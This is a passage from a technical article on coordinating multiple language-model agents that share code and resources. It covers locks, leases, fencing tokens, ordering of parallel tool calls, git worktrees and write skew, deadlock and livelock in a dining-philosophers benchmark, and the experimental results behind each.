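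A stronger operation, compare-and-swap, replaces a value only if it still equals an expected one. Each agent tries to replace "empty" with its own name. Only one succeeds, and the others can read that agent's name. Git's rule for accepting a push is a compare-and-swap on the whole repository. It replaces version 50 with A's version only if 50 is still the latest.

Developers therefore have to give agents a tool for claiming tasks. Herlihy also proved that reads and writes can't be combined to build a wait-free test-and-set, so an agent that can only read and write whole files can't build one. A tool that creates a file only if it doesn't already exist is enough to let agents claim tasks safely.

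### Claims that nobody checks, and work that nobody records

A claim also has to stop other agents from starting the task. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two Codex agents translating a program called libexpat into assembly language. Both implemented the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. An agent can overlook or ignore a note, but if it tries to claim a taken task with a test-and-set, it gets an explicit refusal.

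Even a perfect lock only stops agents from doing the same task at the same time. Once an agent releases its claim, another can claim the task and do it again. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this with 32 simulated agents that followed fixed rules and used no language model. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task. Locks alone reduced this to 64%. When the agents also consulted a shared record of finished tasks, the repeated share fell to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round rose from 2.33 to 8. Sarkar programmed the agents to skip any task on the record, so the zero is expected. The 64% is more informative because locks alone might seem sufficient.

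In the C compiler project, the code and its tests could serve as the record, since a test that passes no longer needs fixing. Git's push rule also helps, because an agent can't push a claim until it has fetched the latest version, which includes any finished work that others have pushed. After fetching, the agent still has to check that the task needs doing, because it may have chosen the task from an older version.

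### Cursor's large agent teams

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had much less success with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, both by Lin, describe experiments from early 2026 in which teams of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and later GPT-5.2, built a web browser.

At first all the agents had equal status and used one shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it. But agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, tried to acquire it when they already held it, or changed the file without locking it. Lin reports that more prompting didn't help, and that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three.

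That slowdown gives a rough idea of what share of their time the agents held the lock. If the lock was the only bottleneck, and each agent held it for a fraction f of its working time, any number of agents together could do the work of at most 1/f agents. A throughput of two agents means f was about one half. Updating a line in a file shouldn't take half of an agent's working time, so the agents were probably thinking, or even doing their tasks, while they held the lock.

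Carlini's locks may have caused less trouble than Cursor's because each covered only one task. An agent on the C compiler also held its lock for the whole task, but the others could choose something else, while at Cursor every agent needed the same file. The two projects used different models and programs, so the comparison can't show how much the type of lock mattered.

Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control on the shared file, which Lin found simpler and more robust. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. Concurrency control can prevent two agents from taking the same task, but it can't ensure that any agent takes it.

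The next designs separated planning from doing. In the final version, planners divide the project into tasks and can hand parts of the project to additional planners. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Each task must still go to a single worker, but the agents no longer negotiate this through a file. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour.

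Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of central assignment. In their system, an Advisor agent gives each worker a specific experiment. When they removed the assignments and restarted from the same saved state, average progress fell in every comparison, and workers repeatedly implemented the same features. The Advisor used only about 0.2% to 0.5% of the tokens, so assignment can take little compute, at least when one agent can keep an overview of the work.

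Cursor tolerated some collisions. When it required each commit to be completely correct, a small error could halt the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin instead accepted a small, steady error rate, with a final pass to fix errors before release. This approach is reasonable for code that nobody is using yet, but not for a live database.

### Agents that stall while holding a lock

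A lock file stays until someone deletes it, so an agent that crashes can block its task forever. The standard fix is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. But an agent that is only slow may keep working after its lease expires.

Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file and then pauses. The lease expires, a second program takes the lease and changes the file, and then the first program resumes and writes its outdated version. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the program can pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

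The solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program takes the lease. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34, and each includes its number with every write. Once the storage has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any with 33. This method doesn't depend on clocks, but the storage has to check the numbers.

Ordinary programs rarely pause for several minutes, but an agent can take that long to produce a single change. *Token Coherence* (2026) proposes leases of 30 seconds by default for agents that edit shared documents. If the agent doesn't commit before the lease expires, the system returns to the last committed version. The paper acknowledges that this can discard a valid write because the model was still generating it.

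A longer lease reduces this risk but keeps the task blocked for longer after a real crash. Sarkar's agents renew their leases while they work. The software around a language model could do this automatically, so that renewal doesn't depend on the model. But that software may keep renewing the lease for an agent that is stuck repeating the same steps, because it can detect whether the agent is active but not whether the agent is making progress.

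Git doesn't check fencing tokens by default. Suppose A stalls on a compiler task, someone deletes A's lock file, and B claims the task. When A recovers, git will reject its first push as out of date. A can then fetch the latest version, merge its work and push again, and git will accept that push even though A no longer owns the task. To prevent this, the central repository would have to check each push against the current claim.

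Whether this is worth the trouble depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent duplicated effort from locks that protect data. Two agents that write the same part of a compiler waste tokens, but their work still has to go through tests and a merge before it reaches the final code. If two agents change the same live database, the second write may destroy data, so the database needs to reject the outdated write.

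Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a locking method for the data store Redis. *The Redlock Algorithm* describes his dispute with Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, who defended Redlock's timing checks as safe in practice. Both agree that fencing gives a stronger guarantee where the storage supports it.

Fencing can't reverse what the previous owner has already done. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses a new number to refuse the old owner's later requests, but never as evidence that an earlier request had no effect. If A sent an email before its lease expired, B's higher token won't stop B from sending it again.

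### Five tool calls in one turn

Operations can run in the wrong order even with a single agent. Many models can request several tool calls in one turn, before receiving any of the results. In LangGraph, the agent framework behind deer-flow, the ToolNode component starts all of these calls together.

Khan tested this with a task that required five steps in order: create a database, run its migrations, add reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask the model to make calls in parallel. When a model put several calls in one turn, it listed them in the right order. ToolNode then ran them at the same time, and each took effect when it finished.

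| Model | Turns with several calls | Of these, effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 30 | none |

gpt-4o-mini requested all five steps at once in 18 of its turns, and the effects were out of order every time. In the 12 turns with only two calls, this happened 4 times. When Khan gave all the tools the same delay, the effects always followed the listed order. With unequal delays, the fastest tool took effect first, so live traffic could go to a database that didn't exist yet.

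In all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode returned results in the order the calls were requested, even in the 24 turns where the calls took effect out of order. A developer reading the conversation would therefore see the database created first and traffic switched on last.

Khan used the real ToolNode and real model output, but simulated the tools and their delays. The delays determine how often the order changes, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate for real deployments. Real tools might also make the fault easier to notice. For example, a migration tool would normally return an error if the database didn't exist, and that error would appear in the conversation. The fault would stay hidden if the calls succeed in any order, such as two calls that set the same option to different values.

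Linearizable tools would not have prevented any of this. Linearizability preserves the order of two operations only if one has returned before the other is called. ToolNode starts all five calls before any has returned, so linearizability allows them to take effect in any order. Traffic can therefore be switched on before the database exists, even if every tool is linearizable.

Herlihy's model avoids the problem by assuming that each process alternates between a call and its response, so it never has two calls in progress. An agent that makes five calls at once breaks that assumption and behaves more like five processes that each make one call. Checking for serializability wouldn't reveal the fault either. There is only one agent, so if its whole task is one transaction, the precedence graph has one node and can't contain a cycle.

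Khan replaced ToolNode's parallel execution with a version that waits for each call to return before starting the next. None of the 33 sets of calls then took effect out of order. This version is slower, because five independent calls that take two seconds each would need ten seconds instead of two. Only calls that conflict need a fixed order, so a framework could run file reads together and make the writes wait, provided the tools declare what they read and write.

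It is debatable whether ToolNode or the model is at fault. Arguably, a model that puts calls in the same turn is declaring them independent, and gpt-4o-mini was wrong to do so. Khan replies that no specification requires models to follow this rule, so a developer who switches from Claude Haiku 4.5 to gpt-4o-mini could introduce the fault without changing any other code. At least one user of LangGraph's JavaScript version has asked for an option to run the calls in sequence. Such an option seems safer for tools that change anything, because the framework can enforce the order and a prompt can't.

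Running the calls in sequence restores their order, but doesn't let the agent see one result before requesting the next call. If creating the database fails, the executor will still run the other four calls unless it is programmed to stop at the first error. Similarly, an agent that requests "claim this task" and "edit this file" in one turn requests the edit before learning whether the claim succeeded. Even a perfect test-and-set protects the file only if the agent, or the software running its calls, checks that the claim succeeded before making the edit.

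## Coding agents that edit separate copies of one repository

Agents that each edit their own copy of the code don't have to claim a file before changing it. Carlini's agents each had a full copy of the repository. Git also offers a lighter kind of copy, the worktree, which its manual describes as an extra folder of files attached to an existing repository. Each worktree has its own files and usually its own branch (a separate line of changes), but they all share one history.

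Anthropic's documentation explains how to run each Claude Code session in its own worktree, so that one agent can build a feature while another fixes a bug. Subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task, can have worktrees too. Anthropic's /batch command splits one large change into 5 to 30 parts and gives each part a worktree.

### What a merge checks

When two agents have finished, git combines their branches in a three-way merge. It finds the latest version that both branches share and compares each branch with it. If only one branch changed a passage, git takes that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to resolve it.

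Giving each agent its own worktree comes close to snapshot isolation. An agent reads the version of the code it started from, plus its own edits, and the other agents don't see those edits until the merge. Git checks for overlapping writes when it merges, but doesn't check what each agent read. If a file holds the number 100, and agent A changes it to 110 while agent B changes it to 200, git reports a conflict, so neither update is silently lost.

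But git is more permissive than snapshot isolation. Suppose two agents each have to add 10 to a value that starts at 100. Both write 110, and git merges the identical changes without a warning, as it does with identical claim files. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given 120, and snapshot isolation would have aborted the second agent. Git also merges edits to different parts of one file, which can produce a version that no agent has read or tested.

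Write skew also goes undetected when the copies are merged. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent searches a codebase for uses of the attribute providing_args, finds none and deletes the definition. Meanwhile, a second agent debugging the program sees the definition and adds a line that uses it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without conflict, but the program now refers to an attribute that doesn't exist.

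Either serial order would have prevented this. If the deletion had come first, the second agent would have found no definition to use. If the new line had come first, the first agent's search would have found it. The precedence graph has an arrow from the first agent to the second because the search came before the new line, and an arrow back because the second agent read the definition before the first deleted it. Both arrows start from reads, which git does not record, so a clean merge is no evidence that the history was serializable.

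### How often agents' changes collide

Most of the available figures concern conflicts that git can detect. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges of pull requests (changes submitted for review) by coding agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another one, but left compilation failures and semantic conflicts (changes that merge cleanly but behave incorrectly together) to later work.

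Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time and found that only 7.38% of the pairs changed a file in common. The remaining pairs could still conflict, as the two agents in the write skew did without changing any of the same files.

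Comparing the lists of files that pull requests changed doesn't predict even textual conflicts well. In a smaller sample, 79 of 167 conflicts were between pull requests that had changed no files in common. These pull requests had started from different versions of the code, and a three-way merge also compares the changes each branch inherited from its starting version. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Because a trial merge on a local copy took a median of 0.02 seconds, they recommend running one for every pair.

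*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether merged code works. Two agents in separate containers each added a feature to the same library, and the researchers merged the results and ran the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, pairs succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The researchers chose features that overlap, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary pairs of tasks.

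The agents could also send each other messages, which substantially reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents can evidently agree on who edits which lines and still write changes that don't work together.

### The Django refactoring

Mraz and colleagues work through a larger case in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Signal class lets one part of a program notify others of an event. In version 4.0, Django's developers removed the providing_args argument from the class's constructor. The agents' task is to make this change throughout the code.

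A supervising agent divides the work into four tasks. The first, T0, removes the argument from the constructor and deletes the attribute that stored it. After T0 finishes, T1, T2 and T3 run in parallel. Each updates the code that creates signals in one part of Django and the tests for that part. A merge step then reconciles any file that several tasks changed, and a final step runs the whole test suite before publishing the branch and opening a pull request. The agents work on a shared local filesystem, not in worktrees, but the plan also assumes that parallel tasks will write different files.

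T1 and T2 break that assumption. Both change tests/dispatch/tests.py, which contains a shared fixture, the code that sets up the conditions for a test. The merge step reconciles the two versions, but one fixture shadows the other, so one task's setup never runs. This is easy to miss because Python lets a file define the same name twice and uses the later definition. The tests still pass, but they now run against the wrong fixture and no longer check what that task's agent intended.

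The other fault involves a dependency missing from the plan. The plan makes T2 wait for T0 because T2 needs the new constructor. But T2's debugging code also reads the stored providing_args attribute, which T0 has deleted. Every task reports success, and the error appears only when the final test suite runs the debugging code.

Mraz and colleagues compare this second fault to a stale read, but it differs in that T2 started after T0 had finished and could have seen that the attribute was gone. A serial run in the order T0, T2 could contain the same mistake, so serializability alone wouldn't rule it out. A record that T2's code depends on the attribute would help, because the software could compare it with T0's deletion.

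### What ordering the conflicts achieved

Mraz and colleagues ran this refactoring and three other coding tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alternated as planner and worker, and the results are averages over five runs. The researchers compared four ways of scheduling the work:

- Sequential: one task at a time.
- Uncoordinated: as many tasks at once as possible, with the plan's dependencies relaxed.
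- Task-ordered: parallel tasks that respect the order in the plan.
- Conflict-ordered: parallel tasks that also wait for each other if they conflict.

In the easiest task, fixing a pattern-matching bug, the issue included a diagnosis and a list of files to change. Even without coordination, later agents fixed earlier agents' errors, and the run was up to 2.4 times faster and about 26% cheaper. Mraz and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which already contained all the important dependencies. An agent that knows what the finished code should look like can recognise a half-finished version and complete it.

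The next two tasks, a mathematical error and a fault in merging media objects, are less informative about concurrency because every planner produced a defective plan, regardless of the schedule. Parallel work was still faster.

For the Django task, the researchers supplied a human-written plan. Sequential execution succeeded. Following only the task order took about 40% less time but saved no tokens and gave a broken result. The researchers then gave the failed plan to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and produced a conflict-ordered version. That version succeeded with both models, ran 1.23 times faster than sequential execution, and used a similar number of tokens.

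A speedup of 1.23 means about 19% less time, so ordering the conflicts lost roughly half of the time that parallel work had saved. Finding the conflicts also took a failed run. Together, the failed and repaired runs took about 1.4 times as long as sequential execution, so a team that needed the refactoring only once would have finished sooner by running the tasks in sequence. Ordering the conflicts saves time if the software can find the dependencies during the first run.

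Mraz and colleagues' conflict-ordered schedule provides serializability as long as the record of reads and writes is complete, although they think serializability doesn't suit long, nested agent tasks. If conflicting tasks never overlap, every arrow in the precedence graph leads from one task to another that started after the first finished, so the graph can't contain a cycle.

### Why an agent's footprint is hard to know

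Conflict ordering depends on each task's footprint, which Mraz and colleagues define to cover the agent's context and files, the plan and task records of the software that assigns the work, and outside systems such as databases. Because an agent plans as it goes, T2's dependence on the deleted attribute might not become apparent until partway through the task.

Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent receives through its instructions and tool calls, including searches, which they treat as reads of a condition (predicate reads). When an agent searches for providing_args and finds nothing, the log should contain the search itself. The software could then repeat the search just before accepting the deletion and find the line that the other agent had added.

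The log also needs a defined unit to track, such as a file or a function. If it tracks whole files, two agents that edit unrelated functions in one file appear to conflict, and one has to wait or start again unnecessarily. Tracking functions may miss real dependencies. For example, a function-level log could show that T2 used Signal's constructor but not that T2 relied on a stored attribute. Mraz and colleagues leave open whether to track files, functions or interfaces.

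In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured how much of an agent's reading a log can capture. S-Bus is software that sits between agents and a store of shared text. It logs the version of each item an agent fetches and rejects a commit if any other item in the agent's log has changed since. The agents don't have to declare anything.

In 8,400 steps by GPT-4o-mini agents on coding tasks, 73.9% of references to shared items were to items the agent hadn't fetched in that step, so S-Bus couldn't detect those references. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten kinds of task. The agents were mostly working from memory, so an agent might fetch an item in step 5 and rely on it again in step 12, when the text in its context may be out of date.

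The remedy is to keep the log for the whole session, so that the check in step 12 still uses the version from step 5. With this change, the log covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. However, a language model judged 32% of these claims to be false, and a human annotator judged 49% to be false. Khan therefore puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%. This seems too pessimistic, because a log that holds 99.8% of the claimed items also holds nearly all of those that agents really used. The false claims are a better reason to expect false conflicts than to doubt the log's coverage. Khan's figures don't measure how many items agents used without saying so.

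Another of Khan's tests shows why the log has to keep the version that the agent saw. When the software detected that an agent was referring to an item from memory, it fetched the latest version without making the model rewrite its answer. This updated the log but not the agent's text, and the result was as corrupt as with no check.

Strict checking can also cause many retries. Khan had four GPT-4o-mini agents design a data pipeline, each writing one component and reading all four. Without the check, 92% of commits relied on an outdated version. With it, none did, but S-Bus rejected about as many commits as it accepted. In a separate experiment where each agent wrote its own item, the combined text was coherent in every trial, whether or not the agents had read outdated versions. Many conflicts found by such a check may therefore be harmless.

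### Checking file versions at every write

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate copies postpone conflicts until they take a lot of work to fix. The paper's system, STORM, puts all the agents in one workspace and gives every file a version number. When an agent tries to write, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read has changed since. If one has, STORM rejects the write and returns the current contents, a summary of what changed and a list of outdated files. It then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

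This is optimistic concurrency control applied to each write instead of each task. After a conflict, an agent loses one edit instead of an hour of work. But the guarantee is weaker, because a write stays in place even if a file the agent based it on changes afterward. This is how the canary on the Kubernetes cluster got the bad image.

STORM would catch the write skew if the first agent deletes the definition before the second writes its new line. The second agent has read the file with the definition, so STORM rejects the line. If the second agent writes its line first, STORM could miss the write skew, because it can reject the deletion only if it has recorded the first agent's search. It records the files that agents open in its editing tool, and a command-line search wouldn't appear in that record.

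Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries from which the benchmark's creators removed the code but not the tests. They compared it with a single agent and with a worktree system by Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, in which a manager assigns tasks to up to four agents and merges their branches. Geng and Neubig had already tested their system on the same benchmark with other models. The figures are the average percentage of tests passed per library:

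| Model | Tested by | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Geng and Neubig | 53.1 | 59.1 | – |
| MiniMax 2.5 | Geng and Neubig | 42.3 | 57.0 | – |
| GLM 4.7 | Geng and Neubig | 42.9 | 46.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Liu and colleagues | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Liu and colleagues | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Liu and colleagues | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

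Teams of agents using worktrees outscored a single agent in all three of Geng and Neubig's comparisons but scored lower in all three of Liu and colleagues'. The newer models did better alone, which left less to gain from a team. A few very low team scores also account for much of the difference. With Sonnet 4.6, the worktree team passed 0.3% of the tests for one library and 5.8% for another, where the single agent passed 99.7% and 100%. Without those two libraries, the worktree team would have outscored the single agent.

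STORM beat worktrees with every model, but version checking explains only part of its lead. STORM's agents also write a comment stating the purpose of each block of code. Without these comments, its score with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.5 to 70.9, which erased more than half of its lead over worktrees. By share of all tests passed, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM without comments scored 26.6% and worktrees 24.6%. Telling other agents what a piece of code is for may matter more than rejecting outdated writes.

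The STORM paper acknowledges that an agent can bypass the check by changing a file from the command line, and that files many agents need become bottlenecks because STORM tracks whole files. *AgentRoom* (2026) avoids rejecting edits by merging simultaneous changes character by character within two seconds, and it lets agents claim files. But a character-level merge doesn't check what an agent has read, so it would also allow the write skew.

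A single agent avoids all of these conflicts because its execution is serial, so a team has to justify its extra cost. With Sonnet 4.6, the whole benchmark cost $66 for a single agent, $212 for worktrees and $292 for STORM. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied OpenAI's Codex, whose subagents share one workspace. On randomly chosen tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and two later models, parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

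### The case for copies

Separate copies still have advantages over a shared workspace. An agent can break the build in its own worktree, run tests and try something else without disturbing anyone. If the attempt fails, deleting the worktree and its branch removes all its edits. Serializability depends on the system being able to discard an aborted transaction this way, and a repository is one of the few places where agents can do so.

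Separate copies also allow changes to be checked before they are published. In Geng and Neubig's system, each agent runs the relevant tests before submitting its work, and an agent whose branch conflicts with the main one must fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict itself. If a project merges one branch at a time and tests the combined code before accepting it, the tests can catch write skew that git misses. A test that runs the new debugging line would fail because providing_args no longer exists. A person can then review the pull request before anyone outside the team depends on the change.

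Tests and reviewers catch only the problems they check for. The whole test suite passed despite the shadowed fixture because the fault was in the tests. A reviewer who sees one pull request at a time would also have trouble finding write skew, since each change is correct on its own. The final check works best for rules that a program can verify throughout the code, such as the rule that every name refers to something that exists.

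Planning can reduce the conflicts that reach this check. Anthropic advises developers to give parallel agents tasks that touch different files and to run tasks that share files one after another. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents also declare their intended changes before they write, so that software can refuse incompatible plans early. But the tasks in the Django plan also looked separate, and agents can declare only the dependencies they already know about.

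### Where no copy can be made

A worktree contains only the repository's files. If two agents work in separate worktrees but their tests use the same database, one agent can delete rows that the other is testing, so each agent also needs its own database.

Even the files are only partly separate. Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main copy, but it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still change the main copy. Worktrees of one repository also share some settings. If a user permanently approves a command in one worktree, the approval normally applies in all the others.

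Separate copies don't help in some systems. Mraz and colleagues name supply chains, scheduling and incident response, where changes take effect immediately and are often irreversible. An agent could rehearse a delivery schedule on a copy, but the trucks would still follow the live schedule. They want outside services to offer low-overhead private versions and provisional writes that take effect only after confirmation. Until a service does so, agents that use it have to coordinate on the live state by waiting for each other or repairing conflicts as they arise.

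## Language models as dining philosophers: deadlock and livelock

Agents that wait for each other can get stuck in a deadlock. In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, Dijkstra (1971) described what became the standard example. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. In the obvious program, a hungry philosopher takes the left fork, takes the right fork, eats, and puts both down. If all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right one, which a neighbour holds. Two agents can deadlock in the same way if each locks one file and then needs the file the other has locked.

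### Breaking the circle

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions in 1971 that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

- Only one agent at a time can use a resource (mutual exclusion).
- Agents keep what they have while they wait for more (hold and wait).
- Nobody can take a resource from the agent that holds it (no preemption).
- The agents form a circle in which each waits for something the next one holds (circular wait).

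Removing any one of the conditions for deadlock is enough to prevent it. Giving each agent a separate copy of the repository removes mutual exclusion. A command that takes both forks in a single step means no agent holds one fork while waiting for the other. Aborting an agent and taking its locks removes the condition that only the holder can release a lock.

A global order on the resources removes the fourth condition, circular wait. Suppose the forks are numbered 0 to 4 and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first. Four philosophers still start with the left fork, but the one between forks 4 and 0 now starts with the right, which is enough to prevent deadlock. In a circular wait, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one, whose holder would be waiting for a still higher one. This is impossible because the fork numbers would have to increase at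 every step around the table and still return to the first number.

Agents could follow this rule by locking files in alphabetical order, but they often don't know which files they need until they have started work. An agent that has locked routes.py and then needs models.py must release routes.py, then lock models.py and routes.py in that order. By then, another agent may have changed routes.py.

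Dijkstra found this solution ugly because the order is arbitrary, and would accept it only if delays were extremely rare and always very short. The order prevents circular waits, but a philosopher can still hold one fork while waiting for a neighbour to finish eating, and another philosopher can be waiting for that fork. If each agent holds its files for minutes, the last in such a queue may wait a long time.

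### Victims, starvation and livelock

A system that grants locks in any order has to detect deadlocks after they form. It can keep a wait-for graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent holding the resource it needs. If each resource has only one holder, a cycle means a deadlock. The system then aborts one agent in the cycle, as happened to agent B on the Kubernetes cluster.

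A system that breaks deadlocks by restarting the agent with the least work to lose may choose the same agent again, because an agent that has just restarted has little to lose. If this keeps happening, the agent starves, meaning that it never finishes its task while others finish theirs. Giving priority to agents that have already restarted several times avoids this.

The graph also covers only the waits that the system records. If A waits for a message from B while B waits for A's lock, a lock manager records only B's wait, so it can't detect the cycle. A timeout would end the wait, but it can't distinguish a deadlock from a slow agent.

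In a livelock, nobody is waiting, so the wait-for graph has no cycle. The two agents that kept halving x and y were in a livelock. Philosophers can livelock too, if each takes the left fork, finds the right one gone, puts the left one back and tries again at the same moment as everyone else. Dijkstra called a similar pattern "After you"-"After you" blocking.

Language models can recognise a livelock without escaping it. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, groups of ten agents adjusted their guesses using feedback on the whole group. Some groups alternated between neighbouring numbers, and the agents often remarked in their reasoning that they were oscillating.

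The usual remedy is randomised back-off. Each agent waits a random time before it retries, and chooses that time from a wider range after each collision. The range has to suit the task. If two agents each work for five minutes between taking their first lock and their second, random delays of up to ten seconds will rarely prevent another collision.

### Why identical philosophers need randomness

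Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program solves the problem if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, and have no central process or memory to consult. Suppose the philosophers act in turn round the table, and each action can involve only one fork. Because they all run the same program from the same state, if the first reaches left, they all do, and they all end the round in the same state. If one of them held both forks at the end of a round, all of them would, which is impossible because there are only as many forks as philosophers.

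Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm solves the problem with coin flips. A hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose the left or right fork, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it too and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first fork down and flips again. Eventually, two neighbours each choose the fork farther from the other, which leaves the fork between them for whichever reaches it first. This keeps happening, so the probability that everyone stays hungry forever is zero. That holds even if the order in which philosophers act is chosen by an adversary who knows every past flip but can't predict future ones.

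Lehmann and Rabin count a run as deadlocked if someone is hungry and nobody ever eats again, so their result also covers livelocks. An individual philosopher can still starve under this algorithm, and they gave a second algorithm that prevents starvation.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model with the same prompt resemble these identical philosophers. Lehmann and Rabin didn't consider language models, so applying their theorem here is an inference. It fits best at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token and is nearly deterministic. At higher temperatures the model samples randomly and the theorem no longer applies, but the agents' outputs may still be too similar to break the symmetry between them.

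*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The copies had ten steps to take eight targets without communicating, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. With identical prompts, they succeeded in 0.7% of episodes at temperature 0, 12.7% at temperature 0.7 and 11.3% at temperature 1.0. Two agents picking uniformly at random from the remaining targets would succeed about 98% of the time under the same rules. The model's samples were independent, but evidently concentrated on the same few targets.

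Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised success at temperature 0 to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. These agents also had instructions to work out a division of the targets and take the share that matched their role. Without those instructions, a Leader and a Follower completed no episodes at temperature 0, so the labels helped only when the agents had a rule for using them.

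Reasoning models can also make the same choice because they base their "random" choices on the prompt. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four agents decide separately whether to participate, with a target participation rate of about one third. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat an identifier in the prompt as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of its range. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Even when the agents were told to choose randomly and independently, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous.

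That task involved no locks, but agents that contend for a file may well share a ticket number or a job identifier. The remedy is to have software draw the random numbers. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own number, three models followed it in all 768 answers. The agents also need a rule that turns the random numbers into different roles. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) showed this in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, using reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. Agents that ranked themselves by random numbers always succeeded in a game that required them to choose different actions. In another test, replacing the ranking with unstructured noise cut the win rate to zero.

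### DPBench

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers at temperature 0.7, for up to 30 steps per episode. At each step a philosopher could take either fork, release its forks or wait, and could see only its own two forks. In simultaneous play, everyone chose before seeing what the others did, while in sequential play they moved one at a time. The table covers episodes with five philosophers and no messages, and gives the share that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes.

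| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

In simultaneous play, random players deadlocked less often than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate about one and a half times as many meals per step as the random players while their episodes lasted. In sequential play, random players never deadlocked, so a model's having no deadlocks there is little evidence of skill.

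In most of Claude's sequential failures, the philosophers spent their turns waiting or reaching for forks that weren't free, and none of them released a fork. These failures involved no circular wait, but DPBench also counts a long period without progress as a deadlock.

One transcript shows how the circular wait forms. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each noted that a consistent order would help, and each took its right fork. The order needed to be on the forks themselves, which would have made one philosopher reach the other way. If everyone takes the right fork first, they can deadlock just as they can when everyone takes the left fork first. Lehmann and Rabin's theorem didn't rule out a solution, because each philosopher had its own name and so they weren't strictly identical, but they had no agreed way to use the names.

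Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often:

| Simultaneous play, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
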